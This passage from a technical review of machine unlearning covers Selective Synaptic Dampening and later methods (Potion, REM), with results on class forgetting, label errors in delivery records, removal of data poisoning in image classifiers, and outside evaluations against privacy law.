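With these settings, every selected parameter loses more than 90% of its value. The threshold makes the rule quite abrupt, since a parameter with importances of 19 and 2 keeps its full value, while one with 21 and 2 keeps less than a tenth. The limit of 1 in the formula has no effect here because it only matters when λ is larger than α. For face recognition, where the classes resemble each other more, Foster and colleagues used α = 50 and λ = 0.1. This practically deletes the selected parameters, leaving them with less than 0.2% of their value.

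The size of the forget set also affects which parameters SSD selects, because the full data include the forget set. If the scores are plain averages over the examples and the forget set makes up a tenth of the data, no parameter can be more than ten times as important to the forget set as to the full data, so SSD with α = 10 would select nothing.

### The 2023 experiments

Foster and colleagues tested SSD on two image classifiers, ResNet18, with about 11 million parameters, and a Vision Transformer, with about 85 million. They tried three kinds of forgetting:

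- *Class forgetting* removes a whole category, such as all rockets from CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes. They also removed individual people from a face recognition model.
- *Subclass forgetting* removes part of a broader category. CIFAR-20 sorts the same pictures into 20 groups, so the model may have to forget rockets but keep the other vehicles in their group.
- *Random forgetting* removes a random selection of pictures from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes.

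They measured accuracy on the retain set and the forget set, and ran a membership inference attack, which is used to infer whether an example was in a model's training data. Such attacks can work because models' predictions tend to have higher confidence on examples they were trained on. Attack success here is the percentage of the forget set that the attack classifies as training data.

The comparison included two methods that train the model to give uninformative answers on the forget set. Bad Teacher makes it imitate an untrained network, and Amnesiac trains it on random labels. The results for removing the rocket class from ResNet18 were:

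| | Original model | Retrained from scratch | SSD | Bad Teacher | Amnesiac |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on retain set | 76.27% | 72.83% | 74.54% | 74.53% | 73.34% |
| Accuracy on forget set | 80.90% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack success | 93.40% | 1.04% | 2.20% | 0% | 29.56% |
| Time in seconds | 111 | 1,805 | 120 | 120 | 147 |

SSD changed only 1.7% of the parameters, but the model stopped recognising rockets and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy on everything else. The attack's success rate fell almost to its rate against the retrained model.

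SSD was about 15 times as fast as retraining on these figures, and the real gap is probably larger. The original model is listed at 111 seconds even though it had nothing to unlearn, so all the times seem to include a fixed overhead such as evaluation. Without that overhead, SSD took around nine seconds. Bad Teacher was just as quick, so SSD's main advantage over it is that SSD needs no further training.

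SSD's improvement over Golatkar and colleagues' method was much larger. On the same rocket task, that method took about eight hours and left the model with 1.18% accuracy on the retain set, which is close to guessing. Both methods use Fisher information, but SSD leaves most parameters unchanged, which probably explains much of the difference.

The rocket result is a favourable example, because rockets were one of the two classes that Foster and colleagues used to search for good values of α and λ. The same settings worked badly on some other classes. When they removed the "baby" class from ResNet18, accuracy on the retain set fell from 76.38% to 44.05%. Raising α from 10 to 20 brought it back to 72.98%, so the method could handle this class, but only if a developer noticed the problem and tried again. When they removed electrical devices from the Vision Transformer on CIFAR-20, the method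 removed too little. The model still classified 53.53% of them correctly, while a retrained model got none right.

### Why zero is the wrong target

After unlearning, Foster and colleagues aim for the attack to succeed as often as it does against a model retrained from scratch without the forget set, rather than as rarely as possible. Any success against the retrained model must come from something other than memory of those examples.

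The "sea" subclass of CIFAR-20 shows why this matters. A ResNet18 retrained without any sea pictures still put 91.47% of them in the right group, because it had learned from other natural scenes. The attack wrongly identified 52.09% of them as training data, presumably because the model was confident about them. After SSD, attack success was only 21.80%. This is a poor match for retraining, because the model's accuracy on sea pictures was 75.35%, worse than that of a model that never saw them. It would be a better result than retraining only if the target were zero attack success.

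An attack success rate that is too low can also reveal which data was forgotten. Foster and colleagues cite an example from earlier work, in which a model that can classify other aircraft calls a Boeing a mushroom. A model that had never seen that Boeing would probably still recognise it as an aircraft, so an attacker can infer from the mistake that someone tried to hide it. Researchers call this the Streisand effect, a term for drawing attention to something by trying to hide it. Bad Teacher had an attack success rate of 0% on the sea pictures, which is even further from the retrained model's rate than SSD's was.

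*RULER* (2026) tested a simplified version of Bad Teacher on tables of records. The method passed tests that looked only at the model's answers. But when the forget set was 1% of the data, it pushed the forgotten records further from the retained ones in the model's internal representations than four other methods did. This could make the forgotten records stand out to someone with access to the model's parameters.

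SSD's tests measure only the model's answers. Golatkar and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which an attacker who can inspect the parameters should learn nothing about the forget set that the retain set wouldn't reveal. Their example is a digit classifier that never answers "9" but may still contain information about nines. By that standard, zero accuracy on rockets doesn't prove that the model has forgotten them. Catastrophic forgetting in continual learning also isn't a form of unlearning, because a network can lose a skill and still hold information about the data it learned from.

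SSD's scores were sometimes higher and sometimes lower than the retrained model's. On the Vision Transformer, attack success for the sea pictures was 82.20% after SSD and 65.96% after retraining. The worst subclass result was for babies on ResNet18. The retrained model still put 80.03% of the baby pictures in the right group, presumably because it had learned from other pictures of people, but the model treated with SSD put only 8.85% there. SSD had removed much of what the model needed to recognise babies as people, along with what it had learned from the baby pictures.

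The random forgetting results are weak evidence for SSD, although they look much better. On ResNet18, attack success was 72.65% after SSD, 74.22% after retraining and 75.78% for the original model, which hadn't forgotten anything. The original was therefore as close to the retrained model as SSD was, and on the Vision Transformer it was closer. Random pictures resemble the ones that remain, so removing them changes the model's answers very little, and this test can hardly distinguish successful unlearning from doing nothing.

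Foster and colleagues concluded that SSD came closest to retraining on average, but acknowledged that the field had no agreed way to evaluate unlearning. Their class results support the claim that a model can stop recognising a category without further training, at least with well-chosen settings. The subclass results are weaker evidence that the model then behaves like one never trained on the data.

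## Later unlearning work and the tests it passed or failed

Foster and colleagues acknowledged three weaknesses in SSD. It comes with no mathematical guarantee that a model has forgotten a given example. It works badly if α and λ are poorly chosen. It has no repair step, so damage can build up, and a model can handle only a limited number of requests before its accuracy starts to fall. The lab's next papers mostly dealt with these two settings, and then with a harder problem in which the developer doesn't know all the data that should be removed.

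### Choosing α automatically

SSD's best settings depend on what the model has to forget. Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup tested this on ResNet18 in *Parameter-Tuning-Free Data Entry Error Unlearning with Adaptive Selective Synaptic Dampening* (2024). They found that α values from about 10 to 80 worked for removing rockets as a whole class, but only about 5 to 25 worked when the same pictures formed a subclass. λ hardly mattered as long as it wasn't zero, so they fixed it at 1 and looked for a rule to set α.

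Their adaptive version divides each parameter's importance to the forget set by its importance to the full data. It then sets α at the *p*-th percentile of these ratios, where

*p* = 100 − log(1 + 100 × size of forget set / size of training data)

The paper prints the ratio inverted, which doesn't fit its own selection rule. If the logarithm is natural, forgetting 1% of the data means shrinking the 0.69% of parameters with the highest ratios, and forgetting 10% means shrinking 2.4%. Forgetting ten times as much data therefore changes only about 3.5 times as many parameters. Schoepf and colleagues reason that similar examples share parameters, so forgetting all rocket images at once takes fewer changes than forgetting each one separately. The rule of thumb is plausible, but they support it with experiments rather than a proof.

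The adaptive version fixed SSD's worst failures on whole classes. After ResNet18 forgot the "baby" class, its accuracy on the retain set was 76.10%, compared with 44.05% under the original settings. The Vision Transformer forgot electrical devices completely, whereas after SSD it still recognised more than half of them. Results on subclasses were not as good. ResNet18 put only 34.20% of the forgotten sea pictures in the right group, less than half the share after SSD. Schoepf and colleagues describe this as stronger unlearning, but it moved the model even further from the retrained one.

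A second extension, *Loss-Free Machine Unlearning* (Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup, 2024), removes the need for the labels that SSD uses to compute its Fisher scores. It instead measures how much a small change to each parameter alters the squared length of the model's output vector. A company could therefore make a model forget copyrighted pictures that nobody had labelled. The results were close to SSD's, but the developer still has to choose α. With α = 25, ResNet18 forgot rockets completely, but with α = 50 it still recognised 71.88% of them.

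### Wrong labels in delivery records

The adaptive version is directly useful in supply chains, where people often type records into spreadsheets by hand and make mistakes. Several other unlearning methods are poorly suited to removing the effect of these mistakes, because they make a model forget by training it on random or deliberately wrong labels. If an early order was recorded as on time, for example, teaching the model that it was late would replace one error with another. SSD avoids this because it only shrinks parameters.

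Schoepf and colleagues tested the method on real orders from an e-commerce company that sold clothing, sports goods and electronics. Small neural networks predicted whether each order would arrive early, on time or late. The researchers changed a random share of the labels, trained the networks, and then made them forget exactly the records with changed labels. They did this for 100 random sets of errors and measured accuracy on the most recent fifth of the orders, which they had kept out of training. For comparison, they also tried fine-tuning, which here meant one more pass through the correct records. The middle-sized network, with three layers of 100 neurons, had these accuracies:

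| Wrong labels | Before | Adaptive SSD | Fine-tuning | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 86.34% | 86.35% | 86.32% | 86.62% |
| 1% | 86.38% | 86.96% | 86.87% | 87.24% |
| 2.5% | 86.54% | 87.10% | 86.48% | 86.76% |
| 5% | 86.70% | 87.42% | 86.68% | 86.69% |
| 10% | 86.92% | 87.04% | 86.57% | 86.62% |

With 1% wrong labels, unlearning produced about six more correct predictions per thousand orders. Fine-tuning did nearly as well and retraining did better. With 0.25% wrong labels, there was no significant gain. With 10% wrong labels, the largest network had a lot to forget, and unlearning cut its accuracy from 86.56% to 82.53%. This fits the original warning about damage without repair, although the damage here came from one large request rather than many small ones.

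Strangely, the middle-sized network did better before unlearning when more of its training labels were wrong. Schoepf and colleagues suggest that some errors in the training data may make a model more robust. When at least 2.5% of the labels were wrong, the network also did better after unlearning than after retraining on correct records alone. Removing errors can't fully explain this, because the retrained network was trained without them. Shrinking some parameters may help this network predict new orders, regardless of which records influenced those parameters. Making the network forget a random set of correct records would be a good test of this.

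The test also assumes that the company has a complete list of its errors. A company with such a list could probably just retrain networks this small (the smallest has about 4,500 parameters). The errors in the test were random, but real ones may follow a pattern, like the late logging of Friday deliveries in the lab's 2023 paper on trustworthy AI.

### Poison that nobody has found

In data poisoning, an attacker plants examples in the training data to make the model malfunction. The attacker might add a small white patch to some pictures and label them all "aeroplane". The trained model then works normally on pictures without the patch but labels any picture with it "aeroplane". In a self-driving car, a similar trick could make the model classify a stop sign as a green light.

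Suppose there are 500 poisoned pictures and the developer finds 100. If the developer deletes those and retrains, the new model still learns the same behavior from the other 400. Retraining works here only if the developer has found nearly all the poisoned pictures.

Goel and colleagues set out this problem in *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024), an outside test that included SSD. They poisoned 100, 500 or 1,000 of the 50,000 training pictures and gave each method between 10% and 100% of those. Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup report in *Potion* (2024) that Bad Teacher and another leading method had little success until they were given 80% of the poisoned pictures. SSD was the only method with some success at lower percentages, but it cut the model's general accuracy by 5.68% on average and sometimes by as much as 20%. This happened even though Goel and colleagues had tried 50 combinations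 of settings in each case and kept the best.

SSD probably did better than the others because it doesn't train on the remaining data, which still contains the undiscovered poison. That poison affects the full-data importance scores, but it makes up so little of the data that it hardly protects the parameters behind the trigger.

The first of Potion's two changes is to base the label-free importance score on the length of the output instead of the squared length, which makes extreme scores rarer. Extreme scores are a problem in SSD because, if it wrongly estimates that a parameter has almost no importance to the full data, even a small forget-set score makes the parameter look specialised. SSD then shrinks the parameter, although the whole model may need it.

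The second change is a search for α that doesn't require knowing how much poison there is. The search starts with few parameters and shrinks more at each step. After each step, it checks how often the model still gives the attacker's label to the poisoned pictures that the developer has found, and it stops when this rate falls below a fifth of its original value. Reducing the rate to zero would damage the model, because about a tenth of the pictures really do show aeroplanes, so the attacker's label of "aeroplane" is correct for them.

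Schoepf and colleagues measured how often a model correctly labelled test pictures with the patch, as a percentage of the rate for a model trained without poison. Potion healed an average of 93.72% of the poison across all discovery rates, compared with 83.41% for SSD and 40.68% for retraining. It reduced general accuracy by only 1.41%. When the developer had found a single poisoned picture, Potion healed 68.01%, while SSD had no effect.

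Retraining had a low average, but its results varied sharply between cases. When the developer had found all the poison, retraining healed 99.99% and Potion 94.50%, so retraining is still the better choice if the list is complete and the cost is acceptable. Much of Potion's improvement over SSD came from changes other than its new scores. SSD healed 87.52% with the new search alone, and switching to the existing label-free scores raised this to 92.49%. Potion's new scores, which use the length instead of its square, added the last 1.23 points and also nearly halved the damage to accuracy.

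Potion was less effective in some harder tests with a Vision Transformer. On ImageNet, an image collection with 1,000 classes, it healed 70.83% of the poison when the trigger was a white patch and 68.00% when the trigger was a faint wave pattern across the whole picture. No method worked when the attacker put the patch in a different corner each time and the developer found only one example. Schoepf and colleagues warn that even a little remaining poison could do serious harm, and that developers who trust the method too much may check their data less carefully.

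### Errors that share no pattern

Potion works best when the corrupted examples have a feature in common, such as a white patch. *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) showed that Potion fails when there is no such common feature. Schoepf did this work during an internship at Google DeepMind, with Brintrup and five Google researchers as co-authors. Google DeepMind has released the code, but the paper lists no journal or conference.

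The researchers compared methods by discovery rate and by how regular the corruption was. They used a poison trigger as the most regular kind, swapped the labels of some pictures from two classes as an intermediate kind, and gave random pictures random wrong labels as the least regular. Potion did well on the trigger but badly damaged the model when the labels were random. A few parameters may be mainly responsible for recognising a white patch, but the parameters behind a thousand unrelated mistakes are probably spread across the network. Potion keeps shrinking more parameters until the model no longer produces the wrong labels, and by then the model has lost much of what it needs to label other pictures correctly.

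This can be consistent with the delivery results, where a related method worked fairly well on random errors. The adaptive version changes a set share of the parameters and then stops. The delivery test also measured accuracy on new orders, which doesn't show whether the networks had forgotten the wrong labels.

REM gives the corruption somewhere else to go:

1. Add new neurons, with random starting values, to the trained network.
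2. Train the original neurons to stop giving the wrong labels to the known corrupted examples. This uses none of the remaining data, so it can't bring undiscovered corruption back, but it does damage the model.
3. Repair the model by training the enlarged network on all the data. Every example passes through all the original neurons but only some of the new ones. The known corrupted examples all share the same new neurons, which learn the corruption, while the original neurons continue to unlearn it.
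4. Remove the new neurons, and with them most of the corruption.

The main experiment used CIFAR-10 with 1,000 corrupted pictures and averaged the results over all three kinds of corruption and ten discovery rates:

| | Corrupted pictures classified correctly | Accuracy on clean test pictures | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| REM | 81.16% | 90.54% | 73.40 |
| Retraining | 53.61% | 90.46% | 48.52 |
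| Potion | 49.39% | 53.06% | 36.16 |
| No unlearning | 35.33% | 89.94% | 31.72 |

The combined score is the product of the two accuracies in each run, averaged across runs. Potion scored below the 55.50 of gradient ascent, a crude method that trains the model to get the forget set wrong. REM also scored highest in the test with a Vision Transformer on photographs of house numbers, with 73.27 against 56.36 for retraining.

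Schoepf and colleagues' own comparison suggests that redirection helps REM only moderately, although they call it essential. When they replaced it with ordinary training on the retain set to repair the model, the score was 69.82. With neither the repair nor the redirection, it was 56.40, so most of the gain seems to come from the repair. REM is more reliable than SSD across different kinds of corruption, but its repair step requires the developer to keep the training data, which SSD was designed to avoid.

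### What outside tests say about forgetting

None of this gives SSD the guarantee it lacked. Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025), in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, explain what such a guarantee would require. Training involves chance, so the definition compares probabilities. For every set *B* of possible models,

P(unlearned model is in *B*) ≤ e^ε × P(retrained model is in *B*) + δ

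and the same must hold with the two models swapped. If ε and δ are both zero, unlearning produces exactly the same range of models as retraining, with the same probabilities. If they are small, an observer can learn little from the difference. Nobody has proved such a bound for SSD, so the case for it depends on tests.

*MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025) is one of the broadest outside tests. It compared 23 unlearning methods on the same data, running each with the settings from its original paper. SSD nearly matched retraining in test accuracy when removing a whole class of CIFAR-10 from ResNet18, scoring 83.81% against 84.15%. But its accuracy fell to 50.14% when removing 1,000 pictures from all ten classes, while retraining kept 92.93%.

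SSD also failed when the network had to forget only a fifth of the pictures in one class. The retrained model still recognised 93.40% of the forgotten pictures, but after SSD the network recognised none of them.

These results partly reflect bad settings, which the adaptive version was meant to prevent. That version avoided such a collapse in the lab's own random forgetting test but hardly changed the model. The membership inference attack succeeded on 75.54% of the forgotten pictures, almost exactly as often as before unlearning.

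Whether a method looks private or leaky also depends on which attack the researcher picks. The lab used a simple one based on how evenly the model spreads its probabilities over the possible answers. Li and colleagues used five simple attacks, which often gave different results. After they used Bad Teacher to make a model forget part of a class, one attack classified all the forgotten pictures as new to the model, while another classified almost none of them as new.

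More determined attackers could also compare a model before and after unlearning. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) describes how this can expose data that nobody asked to have removed. Tsiolakis, Perifanis and colleagues studied three other methods in *Evaluating the Defense Potential of Machine Unlearning against Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) and found that one made the retained data easier to identify. These results don't show how well SSD would resist such attacks, but they suggest that a company answering one person's deletion request should also check the privacy of everyone whose data remains.

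### Privacy law and dangerous knowledge

European data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased. A company that used SSD to comply could report that a particular attack had failed, but it couldn't prove that the person's data no longer influenced the model. Retraining without the data would be much easier to defend. Marino and colleagues note doubts about whether unlearning can fully satisfy the right to erasure.

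Marino and colleagues see more promise in using unlearning to comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate and secure. A developer who removes wrong labels to improve accuracy doesn't need a privacy guarantee and can measure the accuracy directly. Finding only some of the errors may be enough. The delivery test fits this use well, although its gains were small. For poisoning, a developer can check whether a known trigger still works. Marino and colleagues cite work by Schoepf and his co-authors as evidence that unlearning can help against poisoning, but conclude that current methods mostly fail to do so.

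To protect against attacks on private data, they prefer differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can influence the model during training. It provides a guarantee, but the developer has to use it from the start. Unlearning remains an option for models that already exist.

The evidence is much weaker for removing dangerous knowledge from language models, because the lab's experiments used image classifiers and small networks for delivery data. For most practical purposes, a classifier has forgotten rockets when it stops recognising them. A language model can express the same knowledge in many ways, and there may be no clear set of examples to use as SSD's forget set.

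Deleting the obviously dangerous documents may not help much either. Marino and colleagues point out that a model could still infer dangerous answers, for example about a biological weapon, from harmless information in the rest of its training data. If so, retraining without those documents wouldn't make it safe, much as retraining fails when some poison remains undiscovered. Poison is easier to remove in one way, because a white patch has no legitimate use. Knowledge about pathogens also helps people develop vaccines, so removing it could make the model less useful for medicine.
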